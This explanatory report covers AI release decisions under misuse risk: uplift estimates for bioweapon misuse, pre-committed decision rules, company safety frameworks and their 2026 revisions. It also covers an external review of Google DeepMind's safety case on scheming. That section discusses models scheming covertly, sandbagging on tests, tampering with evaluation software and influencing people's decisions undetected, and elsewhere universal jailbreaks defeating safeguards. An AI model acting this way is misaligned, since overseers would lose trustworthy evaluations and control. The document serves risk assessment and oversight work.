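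Righetti's central estimate is that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further mitigations. The 90% interval for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), gave a median estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti assumes that AI would also increase the share of people who try, doubling it in the two groups with less training.

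Other forecasts cover the effect of safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The experts judged both measures together, so the company can't tell how much of the reduction is due to AI safeguards. They also judged hypothetical safeguards, whereas the company has to show that its actual safeguards work.

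### Can trials replace the guesses?

The success curves are hard to measure because the probabilities are so small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. By that standard, a study would need roughly 220 people in each group, all working for 90 days, to distinguish the 1% and 8% success rates in the worked example, and about 3,800 in each group to distinguish 1% from 2%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total.

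A smaller trial that finds no significant difference can't justify setting p_pre equal to p_none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing instead, where researchers set the largest acceptable effect beforehand and then test whether the true effect is smaller. A wide confidence interval fails this test even if it includes zero.

The company must therefore choose which experts to rely on for much of the curve. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasts for the laboratory trial were too high overall. Virologists were further off than superforecasters, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. Experts can also underestimate how fast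 AI improves. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

It is also unclear how a change in novices' success should affect the total. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold improvement in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. In the uplift model, multiplying every success rate by five multiplies the risk by five. The two results aren't fully comparable because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents, but the gap shows how much a risk estimate depends on the assumed link between test results and harm.

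### Numbers or qualitative judgment

Some researchers who build these models are wary of using the results. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber study, where experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger for stricter safeguards on whether an AI model can complete the whole attack on AISI's 32-step network, rather than on their dollar estimate.

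Researchers have also long debated whether terrorism risk should be expressed in numbers at all. Righetti notes that because attacks are rare, many researchers favour a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines estimates with a qualitative discussion of the threat. A company that reports an uplift of 70 units may give a false impression of precision if the plausible range is 5 to 1,000. A written judgment that "a few persistent novices might succeed" is vaguer but doesn't hide the uncertainty.

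The best argument for numerical risk estimates is that people can check them. Murray and colleagues point out that a claim that AI "significantly" increases risk is hard to disprove, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage can be compared with later data. Such checks work for common cybercrime but much less well for rare catastrophes. Ten years without an attack would barely help to distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.15%, because the probability of ten such years is about 90% in the first case and 98.5% in the second.

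Even with poor inputs, the company can use the model to find out which disagreements matter. In the worked example, each attempt adds 7 units of uplift. If the threshold T is 100 units, the assistant stays below it with 14 attempts a year and exceeds it with 15. Experts who disagree over whether there will be 3 attempts or 12 don't need to settle the question, as long as they accept the other inputs. If their estimates run from 5 to 50, the decision depends on the answer, and the company should look for better evidence on how many people would try.

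## Fixing the decision rule before the test

The company in the example has a central uplift estimate of 70 units, which is below the threshold of 100, but it may also have an upper estimate of 160. If it sees both estimates before choosing which one to compare with the threshold, it can justify either decision. Writing the decision rule before testing prevents the company from making that choice when it has the most to gain from a particular answer.

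### A complete rule

A complete rule has seven parts. This is how the company might write one for its assistant:

| Part | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Action | Offer this version of the assistant on the public website for six months, with the safeguards listed in an attached record |
| Measure | Uplift for novices on the one known pathway, in units of expected harm per year, from the uplift model |
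| Threshold | The upper estimate must stay below 100 units |
| Uncertainty | Experts give a range for each input before red-teaming starts. The company runs the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges and from the red-team results, and uses the 99th percentile as its upper estimate. If the red team is still making progress when its time runs out, testing continues |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety decides, after an outside reviewer has seen the red-team data and commented in writing. The chief executive can block a release but can't order one |
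| What follows | Below 100, the company releases. At 100 or above, it delays, improves the safeguards and tests again with a new red team. After release, if the upper estimate for the coming month reaches 100, the company fixes the safeguards within a month or restricts the service to identified customers. If neither is enough, it withdraws the assistant |
| What reopens the decision | A new model version, a new tool, a changed filter setting, a publicly shared jailbreak, or the end of the six months |

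The rule covers only the public website, so the connection for businesses would need its own.

Repeating the tests and accepting any pass makes the company more likely to approve an unsafe assistant. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing any one round of tests by luck. If the company runs five independent rounds, the chance that the unsafe version passes at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The company should therefore keep counting a failed round against the assistant until it can show which change fixed the problem.

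### Setting the cutoff from the costs of error

The rule uses the 99th percentile, so the company will accept a 1% chance that the true uplift is above 100 units. It can derive the 1% by comparing how harmful it would be to deploy a model above that limit with how harmful it would be to withhold a model below it.

Let p be the probability that the assistant is unsafe, meaning that its true uplift is above 100 units. If the company releases the assistant, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_release. If it holds the assistant back, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_hold. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

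p × C_release < (1 − p) × C_hold

which rearranges to

p < C_hold ÷ (C_hold + C_release)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the company doesn't have to put either one in dollars:

| A wrong release costs | Release if the chance that the assistant is unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| 9 times a wrong delay | 10% |
| 99 times a wrong delay | 1% |
| 999 times a wrong delay | 0.1% |

The ratio depends on whose losses the company counts. A wrong delay reduces its revenue and deprives its customers of a useful product, while most of the harm from a wrong release falls on other people. If the company bears a tenth of that harm and ignores the rest, a ratio of 99 becomes 9.9 and the cutoff rises from 1% to about 9%.

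Another option can also change the cutoff. If the company could keep 60% of the benefits by selling only to identified customers, wrongly withholding the public version would lose only the other 40%. The cutoff for a public release would then fall to about 0.4%, assuming the restricted service adds no risk of its own.

The formula treats every unsafe system as equally bad, although an uplift of 5,000 units is much worse than one of 101. If the company's estimates have a long upper tail, it should also look at the average uplift across its 10,000 runs, because a few very bad outcomes can raise that average a lot.

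The estimate of 70 units fails this rule if it is very uncertain. Suppose the company's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 70 and a 90% chance that the true uplift is between 31 and 159 units. The chance that uplift exceeds 100 is then about 24%, and the 99th percentile is about 224 units. With the same relative uncertainty, the estimate would have to be about 31 or lower to pass. The company can reduce uplift by improving the safeguards, or it can gather better evidence, which narrows the range but may also raise the estimate.

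### A 1% chance of being unsafe and a 1% breach rate

The probability that the assistant is unsafe is easy to confuse with its breach rate, the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the breach rate at about 1%. A company whose cutoff is a 1% probability that the assistant is unsafe would be comparing two different quantities if it took this result as permission to release.

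The breach rate measures the success of individual attacks, while p measures the company's uncertainty about the whole system. An assistant with a 5% breach rate could be safe if each attack takes a day of work and the novice needs 100 answers, but one with a 0.1% breach rate could be unsafe if a single answer is enough and a program can make 10,000 attempts overnight. To calculate p from the breach rate, the company needs the rest of the uplift model, including the number of attempts, the damage per success and the uncertainty in each.

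### Three policies for the life of the service

A rule that applies only on release day will miss jailbreaks that people discover later. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies that cover the whole life of the service:

1. Before release, the developer tests the assistant's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T.
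2. After release, the developer keeps testing. Red-team members can spend months looking for jailbreaks, search the internet for them, and buy them with the amount of money a novice would have.
3. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer corrects the deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the developer's cautious estimate of how long a correction will take. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a collapse of the safeguards. In each run, novices began attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. The researchers combined many runs to see how the rate of successful attempts changed.

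In this simulation, the risk rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared and levelled off at a new, higher rate. It took three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to cause harm, even with an assistant that answers everything. The developer could therefore take up to two months to notice the jailbreak and still have a month to respond.

The three months came from example settings, so a real company would have to run the simulation with its own. It also depends on three assumptions:

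- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant is exactly as helpful as the pre-mitigation version.
- How fast a novice's chance of success grows depends only on the current chance and on which assistant is available. This lets the simulation handle someone who is halfway through an attempt when the safeguards fail.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts there are or when they start.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

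The time available for a correction also depends on how far uplift is below the threshold at the start. Suppose that after a collapse, uplift rises linearly over a year from its current level to the unprotected assistant's 490 units. Starting from 70 units, it would pass the threshold of 100 after about 26 days, less than the month allowed for a correction. Starting from 31, it would take about 55 days. These are rough estimates, since the first successes would probably come later than a linear rise implies, but they give the company another reason to want a wide margin on release day.

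Restricting access doesn't take back the answers novices already have, so the risk may stay high for a while after the company acts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers run response drills before release to make sure they can fix a new weakness in the time they planned.

### If-then commitments at AI companies

Several AI companies publish policies that contain parts of a decision rule set before testing. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes their basic form. A developer names dangerous abilities it isn't yet ready to handle and the protections each would require. If a model reaches one of these abilities before the protections are in place, the developer stops advancing its models until they are.

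Painter, METR's policy director, sees two advantages in policies that fix the decision rule in advance. People who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive can support the same policy, since sceptics expect that it will never require anything. In Painter's experience, such policies also lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because executives realise that this work could delay their next model.

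Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

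The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps two commitments to delay. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are worse than theirs.

Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither. For such a model, Anthropic says it will keep its protections at least as strong as the current ones, but it doesn't commit to a delay if they prove inadequate. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't specify when it would pause.

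The policy covers some of the seven parts well. It names the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer as the decision-makers. If a decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

The measure and threshold are much weaker. One threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Two careful experts could look at the same results for the company's assistant and disagree about whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this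 problem and says that outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm, in three areas that include biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

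Painter traces this kind of exception to the earliest proposals for such policies, which METR helped develop. Under those proposals, a developer could exceed its own limits if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. But it would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Without those duties, the exception lets each company use the others' behavior to justify exceeding its own limits. Anthropic keeps part of this idea. If it relies on a comparison with competitors when the risk across the industry is high, it must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

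Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The 2025 version calls for a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of these levels, and an internal governance body judges whether the case is adequate. A safety case is the right kind of document, but the framework leaves the standard for passing largely to that body.

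*Legal requirements.* Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks each developer to define in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to go ahead only if the risk is within that level. This is close to a decision rule, but the developer writes the criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

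### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

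The study looks for pairs of measurable conditions, where one describes the risk and the other describes how well the protections have to work once the risk reaches that level. For the assistant, one pair might be that if the pre-mitigation version helps novices complete any step of the pathway, the safeguards must withstand 200 hours of attack by each red-team member. If the company can't meet the second condition, it should pause. It also needs a risk model to explain why 200 hours is enough.

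All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A promise that safeguards will "robustly" prevent misuse also can't be tested until the company says who will attack them, for how long, and what result would count as a failure.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers conclude that current frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

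The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also involve subjective judgment, and some of the researchers helped write the risk management framework that the criteria come from. The scores came out before Anthropic's rewrite, so the 34% doesn't apply to its current policy. The finding about vague thresholds is more reliable than the exact percentages, since anyone can check it by reading the documents.

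### How the rules met real decisions in 2026

In early February 2026, two weeks before it replaced its old policy, Anthropic had to apply that policy to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming harder to rule out that it had, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a good way to handle a result near a threshold, because the company did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without waiting to be sure.

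In August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after this finding and after another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited who could use its strongest cyber abilities.

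The threshold seems to have made a difference, since OpenAI tightened its controls and restricted the release. But the company was also rewriting its rule while the decision about the model was pending. It may have had good reasons, because when it wrote the framework in early 2025 it could hardly have anticipated hundreds of agents attacking another company together. A developer in this position should publish the model's results under both the old rule and the new one, so that outsiders can tell whether it improved the safeguards or lowered the standard.

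OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that safety concerns can delay a commercially valuable product. To learn more from the decision, outsiders would need to know which standard the model missed, by how much, and what result would allow its release.

Anthropic changed one of its biological and chemical thresholds in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold covers help with novel weapons, and the change made it stricter in one way and looser in another:

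| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system can do | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team can do without one |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Suppose a model significantly helps a team of experts but can't replace a leading specialist. If the possible damage is far beyond that of COVID-19, the model crosses the February threshold but not the May one. A model that can replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, could cross the May threshold but not the February one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so finding it below the threshold wouldn't mean the same thing as finding a model from March below the threshold.

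On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing another delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training and pausing releases are different decisions, and a written rule naming the action would have made clear which one Anthropic had taken.

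Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the six-week delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it requires before training and wanted time to meet them. The company used its discretion to be more cautious, and Mathur notes that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. But nobody could have predicted the delay from a published threshold, and the same discretion would also let a company lower its standards.

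### Fixed thresholds or discretion

Anthropic's experience provides some of the best arguments against fixing too much in advance. In 2024, it stopped specifying its evaluations beforehand because predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It also found that requiring evaluations every three months led its teams to focus on running tests on time when they could have been improving them. Anthropic finished one round three days late and says the extra days produced better evidence. It extended the interval to six months.

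Fixed tests can also become too easy. Painter describes a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, AI models did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. A rule that allows release as long as the model fails certain tasks stops being useful once models can do all of them. Painter suggests that developers may have to use other triggers, such as incident reports or data on how people use the models.

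According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy was that crossing a threshold could require very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. A strict rule could therefore lead to less honest reports about risk. However, the same incentive is also an argument for having someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would keep the consequences in place.

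Companies will also optimise against any bar that regulators write into a rule, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out. If the company knows the red team will use 40 particular requests, it can train the assistant to refuse those 40. It can avoid this by publishing the threshold but keeping the test requests secret from the people who build the safeguards.

A simpler weakness of discretion is that the people who exercise it usually want to release the product. They have spent months on it, competitors are close behind, and the evidence is nearly always ambiguous enough for them to find another reason to go ahead. Without a rule, a company can make a series of small, reasonable exceptions and end up with a decision far from the one it intended.

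It is probably best to fix the decisions that reflect values before the test and let experts adjust the technical ones. The company loses little by settling early how much harm is acceptable, how bad a wrong release would be, who decides and what happens next, because test results can't answer those questions. Experts should be able to change which attacks they try and which tasks they use as models improve, but they should write down each choice before they see the results it produces.

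One of Anthropic's safety goals shows how hard it is to fix the measure. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It set a deadline and said it would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal in October, ahead of schedule, after a comparison with bounties it ran from April to September. Choosing the comparison in advance makes the result more credible, but the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic itself judged what that meant.

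### What stops a developer from moving the line

A developer can usually change its own rule. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

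Between February and July 2026, Anthropic published five versions. Some changes strengthened outside control. In April, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened earlier commitments. Anthropic had promised to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance, but from July it had to share them with only 200 employees or more. It said some information was too sensitive to spread so widely.

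In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stricter tier of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It switched on that tier the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to know whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the original standard had been easy to meet.

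Publishing changes to a decision rule lets outsiders see when a company weakens it, but doesn't stop the company from doing so. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They say that without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

The law adds some pressure, but a developer that can rewrite its framework can avoid a violation by doing so. Some companies also keep a legal compliance framework separate from their main safety policy. According to OpenAI (2026), its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit European and Californian law, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce. *Anthropic Versus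 Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a similar complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin, who describes Anthropic's compliance framework as weaker than its main policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. Amodei's reply included a list of decisions in which Anthropic had put safety first, such as strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to Claude Mythos.

Amodei has since called for laws that would require independent testing and let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model if they judge the risk unacceptable. This would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the model. A regulator would still need a threshold, and could come under political pressure to move it.

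The company in the example can give its rule to an outside evaluator before the red team starts, without waiting for a law, as medical researchers register a trial before they recruit patients. It can also commit to applying any change to the rule only to models whose testing hasn't begun. If it discovers a serious mistake in the rule during testing, it can correct the mistake, publish the result under both versions, and let the evaluator say publicly whether the correction changed the decision.

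## What independent reviewers find in published safety cases

An outside evaluator reviewing a company's safety case must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The company's own staff can check this too, but they have a stake in the answer.

### How a reviewer tests a safety case

To find missing hazards, a reviewer lists the ways the assistant could lead to harm before reading the company's list, then compares the two. Someone who reads the company's list first tends to accept its scope. If the reviewer's list includes a customer connecting the assistant to a payment system and the company's list doesn't, the company needs more support for its claim that only novices on one pathway could cause large-scale harm.

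For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how likely the same result would be if the claim were false:

strength of evidence = P(result | claim is true) ÷ P(result | claim is false)

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't plan an attack, and the model fails a set of planning tasks. A model without the ability would fail them 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, failure is 19 times as likely without the ability as with it, and a reviewer who started out 50% confident in the claim should now be 95% confident. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the tasks are badly designed or the model is holding back, failure is only 1.9 times as likely without the ability, and the reviewer should be only about 66% confident.

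The reviewer also looks for defeaters and checks whether the company has answered each one, or has at least estimated and accepted the risk it leaves. Finally, the reviewer compares the tested system with the deployed one, including their tools, memory and filter settings.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argue that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running). They use test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

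Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. The team then examined the scope of the claim, built a model of the system, worked out its own pathways to harm, searched every step of the argument for defeaters and weighed the test results. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind's conclusion doesn't follow. The team did not test Gemini itself.

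The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, but they couldn't tell exactly what it covered. The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper never defines severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

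The deployment setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote the case for "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The paper doesn't say which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would monitor it.

The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of them, the language model. The other components could supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out its own situation might find a description of it in its instructions, and software that links many harmless-looking steps could produce a harmful result that no monitor flags.

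### The premise about human oversight

DeepMind's safety case depends on the premise that an AI system would need the stealth of the most capable humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind supports this by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million.

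The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure is above it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often a hostile employee or model would succeed.

DeepMind presents an inability argument, but this premise depends on people catching the model, which makes the case partly a control argument. A reviewer would then expect evidence that the oversight works, but the case describes it only in general terms.

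The case requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which appears to give it a safety margin. But a model that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on tests, could make both claims of inability wrong at once. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, partly because they think a model with either one alone could still cause severe harm.

### What the behavioural tests supported

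Barrett and colleagues rated how strongly the tests supported each claim:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support |
|---|---|
| It does worse than people on DeepMind's stealth tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| It fails DeepMind's awareness tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests by giving up too soon, using its tools badly, or noticing the problem and choosing not to act.

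Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which the reviewers treat as weak evidence against the claim.

The team used the ratio described above to guide its thinking but reported its conclusions in words, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to combine. The two people who did this work said that it made them examine the evidence carefully but that its outputs weren't directly useful.

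The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever support such a claim. They say systems capable of severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating this would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, by the 3/n rule. A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as analysis of the system's design, or has to accept a much less demanding target and say so.

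### Missing evidence about the organisation

DeepMind's case is about the model, but a release also depends on the company. Barrett and colleagues argue that a developer must show that it controls changes, so that nobody applies one version's results to another, and that it protects its testing software, which a model working inside the company might be able to tamper with. It must also show that someone has the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure, and that the people who run the evaluations are competent and free to report problems.

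Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices already require evidence of this kind. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar objection, that AI safety cases neglect decisions made before release. DeepMind listed economic pressure to weaken oversight as something that could undermine its safety case, but the case contains no organisational commitment that would address that pressure.

Some of these criticisms depend on what the safety case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the case had influenced the deployment decision or was only research, and they judged it by the standard for deployment. A research paper wouldn't normally include a hazard log or a numerical risk target, so their absence doesn't show that DeepMind deployed the model carelessly. The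 nine near-identical tests and the CrowdStrike counterexample are problems for the case whatever its purpose.

DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review records no reply to the criticisms.

### Narrowing a claim to its weakest evidence

A developer whose evidence is strong in some places and weak in others can still make a claim, as long as it is narrow enough. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule for this. They use "sandbox" for any controlled test environment, from a simulator to a supervised trial, and set out 15 dimensions for judging the evidence it produces. Their rule limits a deployment claim to the level of the weakest dimension that the claim needs:

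support for the claim ≤ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

Each s is the strength of the evidence on one necessary dimension. More evidence on a dimension that is already strong doesn't raise the limit. In one of their examples, a robot passes many simulated tests but makes unsafe contact in the real world because the simulator's gripper was too idealised. Running more simulations with the same gripper wouldn't help. The developer would have to test real contact or restrict its claim to the simulation.

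Suppose the company in the example wants to claim that no lone novice can get usable help from its assistant within two weeks. It has the following evidence:

| What the claim needs | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A red team at least as able as the novice | Experienced contractors, paid a bonus for success | Strong |
| Enough time per person | Most members worked for the full two weeks | Moderate |
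| The same system that customers will use | The company added image uploads after the test | Weak |

The company can limit the claim to the text-only assistant, which removes the weakest item and leaves moderate support. But that claim doesn't cover image uploads, so the company has to leave them out or test them. For DeepMind's case, the same rule leaves the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show exceptional stealth on these tasks. That finding is useful, but it isn't enough to justify a deployment.

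The rule gives only an upper limit, so it can still overstate the support. If a claim needs three independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. The limit also depends on who decides which dimensions are necessary, since a developer can raise it by leaving out an inconvenient one.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report

A safety case about misuse raises different problems. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter tier of safeguards. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed this tier but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards meet the tier's standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers the five parts unevenly:

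| Part | What the report provides | What the public version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | People with a basic technical background who need dozens of answers over weeks or months | Their budget and likely number |
| Risk pathway | Seven ways to get sustained help, such as a public jailbreak or stolen weights | The steps from that help to harm |
| Adapted attacks | A public contest against earlier classifiers, and red-teaming of pre-release versions | Hours of attack on the pre-release versions |
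| Joint failure | A list of layers, with combined blocking rates for the classifiers | How often attacks that beat the classifiers also escape later monitoring |
| Decision rule | "Significant obstacles" on the likeliest paths to harm | A result that would have stopped the release |

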